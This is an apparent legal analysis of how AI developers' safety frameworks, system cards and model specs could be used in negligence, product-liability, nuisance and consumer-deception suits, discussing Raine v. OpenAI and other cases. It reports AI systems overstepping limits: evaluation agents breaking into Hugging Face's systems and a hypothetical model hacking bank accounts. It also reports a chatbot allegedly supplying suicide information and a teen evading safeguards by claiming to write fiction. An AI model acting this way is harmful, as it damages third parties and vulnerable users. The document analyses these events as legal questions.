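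Increased risk is harder to prove. Section 43 of the Restatement (Third), the successor to section 324A, requires the risk to be greater than it would have been without the undertaking, according to the text quoted in *torts inspection by liability insurer* (2014). A developer that promises a test and skips it usually leaves the public about as exposed as if it had promised nothing. Delaware courts require a physical change to the environment or a material alteration of the circumstances, and a broken promise does not meet that requirement.

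The remaining ground is reliance, but the pharmacy whose vaccines spoiled had probably never heard of the developer's framework. A hospital that dropped its own checks on an AI system because the developer had promised to monitor it would have a much better claim, and an injured patient could invoke the hospital's reliance under section 324A. Reliance might also limit New York's rule on strict internal policies. In *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera*, the New York Appellate Division refused to treat the opera's rules as evidence, but it noted that Gilson had not shown that she relied on them to her detriment.

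Section 324A suits a claim against an outside auditor better than one against the developer that hired it. The auditor provides a service to the developer, should know that the service protects other people, and may be carrying out part of a duty that the developer owes them. An auditor that carelessly approved a faulty containment system could face claims from strangers if they suffered physical harm and met one of the section's other conditions.

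### Proof that the developer saw the danger

A policy that does not help establish the standard of care may still show that the company knew about a danger. An opinion in *Slaughter v City of New York*, a case about a fall from a top bunk in a shelter, treats the two questions separately. The shelter's manager had no general duty to fit guardrails, but its maintenance director testified that he and his staff knew unguarded top bunks were dangerous, and residents had complained about the missing rails. This evidence of notice was enough for the claim to continue, although New York law does not let a jury treat the breach of an unusually strict policy as negligence.

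In Dillenbeck's case, the California Supreme Court went further and held that a jury should judge a defendant with superior knowledge by what a prudent person with that knowledge would have done. If Weber knew from the bulletins that buildings and closed car windows muffle a siren, he had to drive accordingly. If he didn't know, his ignorance of his own department's guidance could be evidence of negligence. A developer that had described a model's hacking ability in a system card would face the same difficulty, because its staff either knew about the danger or hadn't read the company's own findings.

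This evidence is most valuable to plaintiffs when a criminal misuses a model and the developer says it could not have foreseen the misuse. A company could hardly say that about a criminal's computer worm if its framework had a threshold for writing worms. The evidence can also help when no criminal is involved. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a user asks a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts to do so. The developer would struggle to call this unpredictable if it had already reported such behaviour in its own tests.

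A general statement that advanced AI carries serious risks is weaker evidence than a specific warning, because it shows that the developer expected some kind of trouble but not that it should have expected the particular theft or break-in at issue. In New York, a general awareness of similar incidents elsewhere may not be enough to establish notice. Och thinks courts will ask whether a reasonable company should have anticipated the category of risk, and that harm that was unforeseeable one year may be foreseeable the next. A risk assessment with a date on it is therefore more damaging the more specific it is, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to discourage such assessments.

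Evidence that a developer foresaw a danger does not prove that it handled the danger carelessly. The difference is greatest for punitive damages. In California, section 3294 of the Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. The plaintiff must also connect that state of mind to an officer, director or managing agent of the company. A risk report that went to the board would help the plaintiff show that senior people knew of the danger. But the same report may describe the precautions that the board ordered, which would make it harder to show that anyone disregarded the risk. The plaintiff's best evidence would be a document showing that senior staff recognised a specific danger and released the model without the safeguard they had been told it needed.

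### Improvements made after an accident

Companies often tighten their precautions after somebody gets hurt, and a plaintiff will want to argue that the new precautions should have been in place earlier. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the plaintiff can't use a later measure that would have made the harm less likely to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The main reason for the rule is that companies might otherwise delay repairs for fear of appearing to admit fault.

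The rule has exceptions. A plaintiff may use a later measure to show that the defendant owned or controlled whatever caused the harm, or that a precaution was feasible, but only if the defendant disputes the point. A developer can usually keep out evidence of feasibility by conceding that it could have isolated its test machines more securely, while arguing that it didn't need to. The plaintiff may also use a later measure to contradict a witness, such as one who testifies that nobody could have made the test environment any safer. Judges tend to apply this exception narrowly, because almost any denial of negligence could otherwise let the evidence in.

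Rule 407 does not cover policies that a company adopted before the injury. In Dillenbeck's case, the city might have argued that employers will stop writing safety rules if plaintiffs can use them in court. The California Supreme Court considered that danger much less serious than discouraging repairs, because safety rules prevent accidents and so almost certainly reduce an employer's total liability. This is plausible for police drivers, who have accidents regularly, but less certain for a developer writing about a catastrophe that may never happen, because the policy creates some legal risk now and its benefit may never be visible.

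The rule also doesn't usually apply to improvements made by anyone other than the defendant, so a plaintiff may be able to show what rival developers changed after an accident. State courts have their own versions. The federal rule applies to strict product liability claims, but California's doesn't, following the state Supreme Court's decision in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974).

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

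Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledged its agents' likely role and published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. Suppose Hugging Face sued for negligence and relied on what OpenAI had published before July.

A plaintiff suing OpenAI over a cyberattack would have at least three useful documents. In *Moving AI governance forward* (2023), OpenAI and six other companies promised that their red-teaming would pay attention to models' cyber capabilities and tool use. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI listed cybersecurity among the dangerous capabilities it tracks. Its definition of "High" capability included automating cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets.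 OpenAI promised safeguards before deploying a High model, and safeguards during development for a model at the more dangerous "Critical" level. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution.

These documents would be strong evidence of foreseeability. Five months before the incident, OpenAI had publicly treated attacks by its models on real computer systems as a serious possibility. It also couldn't blame an outside criminal, since the agents were its own and it was running the test. Arguing that nobody could have predicted this particular target wouldn't help it much.

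These documents would be much weaker evidence of breach. The High safeguards were a condition of deployment, and these agents were in an evaluation. The promise about development applied only to Critical models, so Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI had classified the model as Critical or should have. OpenAI could also argue that it made the February classification out of excess caution, as *Dillenbeck* allows an employer to do. A written rule about isolating test agents would be far better evidence, and Hugging Face's lawyers would look for one in OpenAI's internal files.

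The choice of state law could then matter, because OpenAI is based in San Francisco and Hugging Face in New York. Under California's approach, the jury would probably hear about a specific isolation rule and decide how much weight to give it. Under New York's, the judge would first have to decide whether the rule required more than ordinary care.

A negligent undertaking claim would add little. OpenAI published its framework to describe how it would manage its own models, and Hugging Face would have to show that it had lowered its defences because it relied on that framework. It would also have to show physical harm. If its losses were mainly the cost of investigating the intrusion and securing its systems, even an ordinary negligence claim could fail because the loss was purely financial. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic harm when a model behaves much as a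 serious human wrongdoer would. Breaking into a company's computers is an obvious candidate, but courts would first have to accept his proposal.

The published documents also fall well short of justifying punitive damages. They show that OpenAI knew its models might be dangerous, but it ran the evaluation partly to find out how dangerous they were. To win punitive damages, Hugging Face would need evidence that senior staff knew the agents could reach outside systems and let the test go ahead anyway.

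OpenAI's later reforms would not fill these gaps. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that the company planned changes, and in September OpenAI signed the Accord, which covers unintended hacking by models. In federal court, Rule 407 would stop Hugging Face from using such new controls to prove that the old ones were negligent. OpenAI's technical report might still be admissible, because many federal courts don't regard an investigation as a remedial measure.

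If OpenAI's agents entered another company's systems after September, Rule 407 would not exclude the Accord, the new safety rules or the technical report, because all three would predate that injury. That company could use them to show that OpenAI had known about this specific danger and had decided what to do about it.

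## Safety documents in the lawsuits filed so far

Most people who have sued AI developers over injuries complain about what a chatbot wrote to someone in distress. Safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they often have little bearing on these cases. Lawyers have made more use of system cards, test results and behaviour specifications, though most of their claims about these documents are still unproven.

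### Shortened testing in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *Complaint* (2025) by their lawyers, Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, encouraged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a note. The claims include strict product liability, negligence and unfair competition. It also accuses OpenAI employees of bypassing the company's "established safety testing protocols" to release the GPT-4o model early.

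Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which replaced the original later that year, alleges that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new model on 14 May, and brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May. The family alleges that OpenAI then squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. Much of this comes from press reports and remarks by employees, one of whom recalled that colleagues "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The family would need testimony or internal records to prove these claims.

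A week of testing would look bad to a jury, but the family would find it harder to show that such a short test broke a promise. At the White House ten months earlier, OpenAI had committed to red-teaming but had not said how long it would take. The family also relies on the Preparedness Framework, which they say required evaluation by highly qualified experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems, but they would have to show that GPT-4o was high-risk in that sense. The team responsible for those evaluations was looking for catastrophic risks, so even with unlimited time it might not have tested how the model responded to a suicidal teenager.

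Causation is also a problem for the family, because Adam died almost eleven months after the launch. They must show that longer testing would probably have exposed the fault and that OpenAI would have acted on it. That gap also helps them, because OpenAI had those months to discover the fault from how people used the model.

The family's best evidence on testing comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025. According to the amended complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% in the self-harm instructions category when testers gave it one prompt at a time, but 73.5% in conversations with several rounds of prompts and replies. The family infers that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts before release, although it had designed the model for long conversations.

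This criticism is more precise than the complaint about a single week because it identifies the test that OpenAI should have run. Testing longer conversations required no new technology, so a jury could compare the omission to the missing radios in *The T.J. Hooper*. OpenAI may be able to show that it ran other tests in 2024. It can also point out that a score on selected prompts does not measure how often the model failed in ordinary use.

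On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The family treats this as an admission that OpenAI had concealed a known flaw. But the passage they quote doesn't say when OpenAI discovered the problem, and their complaint leaves open whether it did so before the launch or in the months afterwards. The date matters for punitive damages, which depend on what senior people knew while there was still time to act.

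Both the system card and the post appeared after Adam's death, so OpenAI might try to exclude them from evidence as later improvements. That would be difficult, because neither is itself a repair and California's rule on later improvements does not cover the strict liability claims.

### The changes to OpenAI's behaviour specification

The family's other main argument concerns the written instructions for how ChatGPT should behave. OpenAI called an early version its behaviour guidelines and replaced it with the Model Spec five days before launching GPT-4o. The amended complaint quotes three versions of these instructions.

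| Date | Instructions on suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, do not encourage or enable self-harm, and do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | Keep most of the May instructions, but treat self-harm as a risky situation needing extra care and leave it off the list of disallowed content |

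In the original complaint, the family's lawyers described the Model Specs as "designed to prevent the very harm that killed Adam Raine", which suggests that OpenAI wrote a sensible rule and failed to follow it. They dropped that phrase from the amended complaint and argue instead that OpenAI deliberately weakened the rules to keep users talking. They now use the 2022 guidelines as their benchmark for reasonable care and treat the later versions as part of what was wrong with the product.

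The new argument would give the family much better grounds for punitive damages than a failed safeguard would, if they can prove that executives removed a protection because it reduced engagement. But they can no longer simply hold OpenAI to its current policy. They have to persuade the jury that the old policy was better, and OpenAI can reply that a flat refusal is a poor way to treat someone who has just confided that he is suicidal. Under *Dillenbeck*, an employer may tell the jury that its own rule was overcautious, and the same reasoning should extend to a rule it has since abandoned. Expert witnesses on suicide prevention might then matter more than anyone from the AI industry.

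The wording of the 2022 guidelines also supports the family's argument less than they claim. It covers requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, but the family reads it as a ban on any discussion of suicide. A teenager who describes his feelings may not be asking for such content. A request for advice on a method is more clearly covered, but the later versions also prohibited answers that enabled self-harm. If ChatGPT gave Adam that advice, it violated the instructions in force at the time. The original complaint's simpler theory fits this part of the case better.

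According to the amended complaint, the model was supposed to refuse requests for help with suicide, but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users to clarify what they meant. A user could exploit this by claiming to be writing fiction. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, gave a weaker example when he told Time that the instructions to keep the conversation going and to avoid enabling self-harm contradicted each other. Those aims conflict less than he suggests, because a volunteer on a crisis line stays on the call and still refuses to discuss methods.

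The family must also show that the February changes to the document affected the version of ChatGPT that Adam used. They point out that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing fits their account, but his use might have grown anyway as he became more distressed.

The Raines also want the court to order age verification, refusals that no user can get around, automatic termination of conversations about suicide methods, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor, according to the original complaint as quoted in Hyperdimensional's newsletter article *For All Issues So Triable*. If the court agreed, OpenAI would need the judge's permission to weaken these measures and could not dismiss the monitor.

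### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used it. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI also attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", and noted that its terms of service prohibit users from seeking advice about suicide or self-harm.

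The figure of 100 referrals could help either side. It shows that a safeguard existed and often worked, and the complaint barely mentions it. Hyperdimensional made a similar criticism before OpenAI answered, adding that Adam repeatedly got around the safeguards by presenting his questions as research for a story. But the figure also suggests that ChatGPT's safeguards detected danger 100 times and the conversations continued. The family can ask why the system never did more than repeat its advice.

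OpenAI's own documents make it hard for the company to argue that questions about suicide were an unforeseeable use. Its guidelines had listed self-harm as a category of inappropriate content since 2022, and the February 2025 specification gave "providing self-harm instructions" as an example of how the model might cause harm by doing what a user asked. The company could still argue that Adam's way of evading the safeguards was unusual.

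The terms of service are a weaker kind of safety document because they contain warnings to the user but no commitments about the company's own precautions. Edelson objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". A jury may also doubt that a suicidal 16-year-old should bear the consequences of ignoring the terms.

Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI has also cited its safety testing. That evidence could help it against the negligence claims and punitive damages, but under *Kim v. Toyota* it is not by itself a defence to the strict liability claims. The quality of the tests will also matter. If OpenAI relies on the perfect score from single prompts, the family will cite the 73.5% in response.

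In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the day it filed its answer, OpenAI promised to start with the facts and handle such cases with care. Thubron reports that OpenAI accused the family of quoting the chat logs selectively in the complaint and gave the court a fuller record under seal. Until that record becomes public or a jury hears it, nobody outside the case can tell how the 100 referrals fit with the passages in the complaint.

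### Garcia and the later suits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024, before the Raines filed their case. The company's Character.AI service lets users talk to fictional characters, and Garcia's 14-year-old son had killed himself after becoming obsessed with one of them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

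A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the decision did not establish that Character.AI had been careless or that its safeguards were inadequate. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Character.AI and Google were settling lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, so no jury will now decide those questions in Garcia's case. A settlement sets no precedent about what a careful chatbot company should do, and companies settle for many reasons besides fear of the evidence.

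Seven more plaintiffs or families sued OpenAI in California in November 2025, following *Raine*. One of them, Jacob Irwin, accuses the company of an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing and rush ChatGPT onto the market" (Tech Justice Law, *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2025). In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

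These complaints do not independently confirm that OpenAI cut its testing short, because Tech Justice Law also worked on the original Raine complaint, and Irwin's complaint repeats some of the Raine complaint's language almost word for word. The later allegations that draw on the reports about the week of testing are wrong if those reports are wrong. But if the reports are right, one set of internal records could help every plaintiff who used GPT-4o.

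Lawyers for the November plaintiffs petitioned to have the cases managed together. Their petition, reproduced with the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), alleged that OpenAI had released ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails" and that the industry completely lacked oversight or safeguards. The second allegation makes it harder to prove negligence by comparing OpenAI with its competitors, because it implies that the industry had no careful practice for OpenAI to depart from. The plaintiffs would have to rely more heavily on OpenAI's own documents, or on evidence that a better test was available and worth its cost.

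In First County Bank's case, the victim was not the person talking to the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The bank, as executor of her estate, alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. Adams was a bystander, like the pharmacy with the spoiled vaccines, so OpenAI can't answer her estate by saying that she misused the chatbot or ignored its terms.

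The bank has also sued Microsoft. It alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o through a Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies ran jointly to review models before release, despite knowing that OpenAI had cut testing short. If the bank proves this, Microsoft's role in a review meant to provide an extra safety check could become a basis for holding it liable. Microsoft would be in a similar position to an outside auditor that approved a faulty system, except that it also had a commercial interest in the launch. The bank would still need to prove what the board's members knew and what authority they had to delay the release.

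In Florida, survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. They say the gunman used ChatGPT to prepare, and at least one plaintiff alleges that OpenAI had reduced its safety testing in the months before the attack. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs amended their claims and that OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss those too.

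If courts accept the argument that ChatGPT is not a product, the plaintiffs would lose their product liability claims and be left with negligence, where evidence of careful testing would help OpenAI more. Conway's ruling in *Garcia* goes against OpenAI on this point, but it does not bind other federal trial judges. Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, which raise different questions about its safety claims.

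### The nonprofits' attempt to stop development

In November 2026 four nonprofits, the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI arm in San Francisco. According to Common Dreams, the nonprofits want the court to stop the five companies from developing and releasing new models, which goes much further than asking for damages. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey who filed the case for them, calls the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety.

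The groups rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that they cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. The groups say the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems and continue anyway.

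These statements are decent evidence that executives took the danger seriously, but poor evidence about any particular model. Altman made his remark the year OpenAI was founded, long before ChatGPT. Amodei's figure is a forecast about AI development as a whole, including what other companies and governments do. Neither man was admitting that his company's next release would probably hurt somebody. The "loss of control" incidents the groups also cite are more useful to them, because they involve things AI agents have already done. The companies can answer that the injured businesses may sue for their own losses, and that a few break-ins don't justify halting all development.

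The groups will probably have to overcome an objection that they have no right to sue. Under section 3493 of California's Civil Code, a private party can sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that party. Human extinction would injure everybody in much the same way, so an advocacy group would have to identify a harm of its own that differs from the public's. This requirement is one reason governments bring many of the largest nuisance cases.

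California courts have been willing to apply public nuisance law to a dangerous product. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeal court upheld a ruling against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. The case helps the nonprofits somewhat, because what the companies knew when they promoted the paint mattered to the ruling. But the plaintiffs there were cities and counties, the lead was already on the walls, and the remedy was to pay for its removal. Courts elsewhere have been less receptive. In 2021, for example, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend public nuisance to the marketing of opioids.

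The groups could also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which the Raines are using to seek their injunction. It allows courts to stop unlawful or unfair business practices, so a company that creates a public nuisance may also break this law. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice. Advocacy groups may be able to meet that requirement, because the California Supreme Court held in California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023) that an organisation can qualify by diverting its resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission.

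Even if the groups have the right to sue, the order they want would be extraordinary. A judge would have to conclude that future harm was likely enough to justify stopping five companies, weigh that harm against the benefits of their models, and decide which training runs counted as new development. The companies will probably argue that such choices belong to Congress and the president. They might cite the White House Accord as evidence that the government has chosen supervision over a ban. The groups could reply that the Accord has no legal force. The defendants had not responded to CBS News when it reported the suit.

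### What judges have decided

Courts have issued at least four rulings in the injury cases and a related request for protection, and none decides how much weight a safety framework should get. *Garcia* comes closest to the merits, but Conway was ruling only on a motion to dismiss.

The second ruling, on 3 February 2026, put *Raine* on hold. Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California granted the petition to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine* and First County Bank's, and stayed them all until a coordination judge could take over. OpenAI supported the petition, and the Raines and the bank opposed it. During the stay, the parties could not argue further about whether the claims were legally sound or ask the court to compel the release of documents. This delayed the family's effort to obtain the internal records that could prove or disprove the claim about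 a week of testing. Coordination may eventually give any ruling on those records more influence, because one judge can decide the question for many plaintiffs and a single appeal court will review the decision.

The third ruling concerned the two suits over the Soelberg deaths. Soelberg's estate had sued in federal court, and OpenAI argued that the case should not continue alongside the one for his mother's estate. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged Soelberg to harm himself is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged him to harm somebody else. That distinction could matter later if OpenAI tested for only one of these dangers, but Seeborg did not rule on whether any test was adequate.

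In the fourth case, filed the same month, a woman asked a San Francisco court to protect her from a former boyfriend who she said would use ChatGPT to plan violence. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that Judge Kahn kept the man's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued. The order shows that a court can act quickly on a specific threat, but it set no general standard for how AI companies should monitor their users.

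No judge appears to have decided whether a jury may treat a developer's breach of its own safety framework as evidence of negligence, or its compliance as evidence of reasonable care. The pending motion to dismiss in Florida is unlikely to change that. A judge would more likely rule on the weight of OpenAI's testing after the parties have exchanged internal documents, when deciding what the jury may see.

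## Broken safety promises as deception of customers and investors

A regulator can sue a developer over a false safety claim by showing that the company misled people about something that mattered to them. It doesn't have to prove carelessness or establish a duty of care, and it often doesn't have to show an injury. If a developer tells customers that outside experts test every model before release and then launches one without that testing, the claim is false even if the model never harms anyone.

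### What a regulator or investor must prove

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a company's conduct is deceptive if it says, omits or does something likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about a material point, meaning one likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Even without a misleading statement, a practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

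States have similar laws, which their attorneys general enforce. Florida's courts must give great weight to federal interpretations of section 5, and they can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. For a product with millions of users, the total penalty would depend heavily on how a court counted violations.

Investors rely on securities law, where the requirements depend on how they bought their shares.

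| Law | Who can sue | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 (deception) | The FTC only | A statement, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point |
| State consumer-protection law | The attorney general, and usually consumers who lost money | Much the same, though details vary by state |
| Rule 10b-5 | The Securities and Exchange Commission, and people who bought or sold the securities | A material falsehood or half-truth, told knowingly or recklessly; investors must also prove reliance and a resulting loss |
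| Securities Act, section 11 | People who bought shares issued under a registration statement | A material falsehood or omission in that statement, but not intent and usually not reliance |

Section 11 applies only to registered offerings, but Rule 10b-5 also covers a private company that sells shares to venture capital funds. A developer that exaggerated its testing to raise money could face a claim before it listed on a stock exchange.

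Materiality is likely to be the weak point of a consumer case about a safety framework. Although parents care whether a chatbot will discuss suicide methods with a child, few subscribers choose one because its developer has promised to test for help with biological weapons. The developer could therefore argue that breaking that promise changed nobody's purchase. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but a company can rebut the presumption. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its systems could show more convincingly that a safety promise mattered to it, because it has a practical reason to care how well the developer contains its agents. Investors would also care about a broken safety promise if it might lead to a ruinous lawsuit.

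### Boasts, forecasts and opinions

Many safety statements are too vague to be false. Courts call them puffery, meaning boasts that no reasonable person would rely on. *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that when eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, its spokesman Eric Porterfield defended the company's "industry-leading, age-specific protections". "Industry-leading" is probably puffery. But Porterfield also said that many other AI products lacked these protections, which he said included parental controls and break reminders. Anyone can check whether those features exist and whether competitors have them. OpenAI's claim that half of the teenagers who use ChatGPT for conversation take a break when it reminds them to can also be checked.

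City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* takes its headline from Anthropic's claim to have the "strongest safeguards". That claim has the same weakness as "industry-leading" unless the company specifies which safeguards and rivals it means. Anthropic introduces its account of its voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, as a description of how it is "meeting and working towards" them. The words "working towards" make the statement safer for the company, because it is harder to prove that a company isn't working towards a commitment than that it isn't meeting one.

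Investors have lost cases over broad statements of principle. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit over a health insurer's statements about integrity and compliance, including some in its code of ethics, because they were too general for investors to rely on. But after an explosion killed 29 miners at the coal company Massey Energy in 2010, investors alleged that it had claimed to put safety first while publishing misleadingly low injury rates. A federal judge refused to dismiss that case in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million. Frontier developers that publish a safety slogan next to a test score are in a position similar to Massey's, because a plaintiff can use the score to give the slogan a definite meaning.

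A promise is also hard to sue over, because breaking it doesn't prove that it was false when the company made it. The plaintiff needs evidence that the company never intended to keep it, or went on repeating it after deciding to break it. Congress gave listed companies further protection in 1995. Investors generally can't sue over a forecast if the company identified it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what might go wrong, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false.

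The claim "This model is safe enough to release" is partly an opinion. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015), a section 11 case, that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it formed that opinion. A developer that called a chatbot safe for long conversations after testing it only with single prompts would therefore risk liability. The Raine family makes a similar criticism of how GPT-4o was tested, but an investor would also have to point to a statement the missing test made misleading.

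### How privacy policies became enforceable

The closest precedent for enforcing voluntary safety frameworks is the FTC's enforcement of the privacy policies that websites began posting in the 1990s. No general federal law required these policies. Companies wrote them to reassure customers, and partly to persuade Congress that the industry could regulate itself. The FTC then began to treat them as promises. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of passing members' information to marketers after saying it wouldn't do so without permission, and GeoCities settled.

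The FTC's case against the drug company Eli Lilly shows how the agency can base a deception claim on a general promise. Lilly ran an email service that reminded people to take Prozac, and its privacy policy said that it protected their confidentiality. In 2001 an employee sent all 669 subscribers a message that showed everyone's email address. Nobody suggested that Lilly had meant to expose them. The FTC argued that the promise was deceptive because Lilly hadn't properly trained or supervised the employee, or tested the program that sent the message. Under the settlement, Lilly had to set up a security programme and review it every year. If the FTC used the same reasoning against an AI developer, it could treat a general promise to guard against misuse as a claim that the company had taken reasonable steps to do so.

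Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, argue that settlements like these came to work much like court precedents. The FTC brought well over a hundred such cases, and almost all of them settled, so judges wrote very few opinions. Privacy lawyers instead studied the complaints and orders to advise their clients. Over time the FTC also went beyond the exact words of each company's policy and began to expect certain basic precautions from all companies. Their account suggests that voluntary promises can turn into general norms without a new statute.

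Settlements are still a weak form of law. Each one binds only the company that signed it, usually without an admission of fault, and a company willing to fight may win. LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, refused to settle a data-security case, and in 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against it, ruling that the requirement for a "reasonable" security programme was too vague to enforce. The FTC would face the same problem if it ordered a developer to maintain reasonable safeguards, so it would have to name particular tests and controls. Because only a few frontier developers exist and they can afford to litigate, settlements would also take a long time to accumulate on the scale that Solove and Hartzog describe.

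The FTC has limited power to take money from companies. It generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, although it can seek civil penalties from one that breaks an earlier order or a specific rule. In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the FTC's usual way of winning refunds for consumers directly in court. A first settlement may therefore cost a developer little, but breaking it later could be expensive.

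The FTC's privacy cases over Safe Harbor are especially relevant to the White House Accord. From 2000 to 2015, American companies could voluntarily join this programme by declaring that they followed European-style privacy principles. The FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to be members. A signatory to the Accord that announced it had hired an auditor when it hadn't would similarly be making a false statement of fact, although missing the December deadline for hiring one would not in itself be deceptive. The comparison is imperfect because Safe Harbor's designers always intended the FTC to enforce it.

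Deception is harder to establish when a company has revised its promise. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy that it would define ASL-4, a future tier of safeguards, by the time its models reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had by then set general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had originally promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised the system in October 2024.

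The FTC sometimes holds companies to promises they have since rewritten. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, of renting out information that customers had provided under an earlier, stricter privacy policy. Those customers couldn't take their data back. Anthropic's customers gave up nothing comparable in exchange for the definition of ASL-4, and the company published its revision seven months before the release. A deception case over that promise would probably fail, although the episode supports Obsolete's complaint that the change received too little public scrutiny.

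### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026 and named Sam Altman as a defendant. According to National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026), the suit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. The alleged suppression of warnings could matter most to the fraud count, because fraud requires proof that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. In September Florida also asked for a bar on new OpenAI models without outside oversight.

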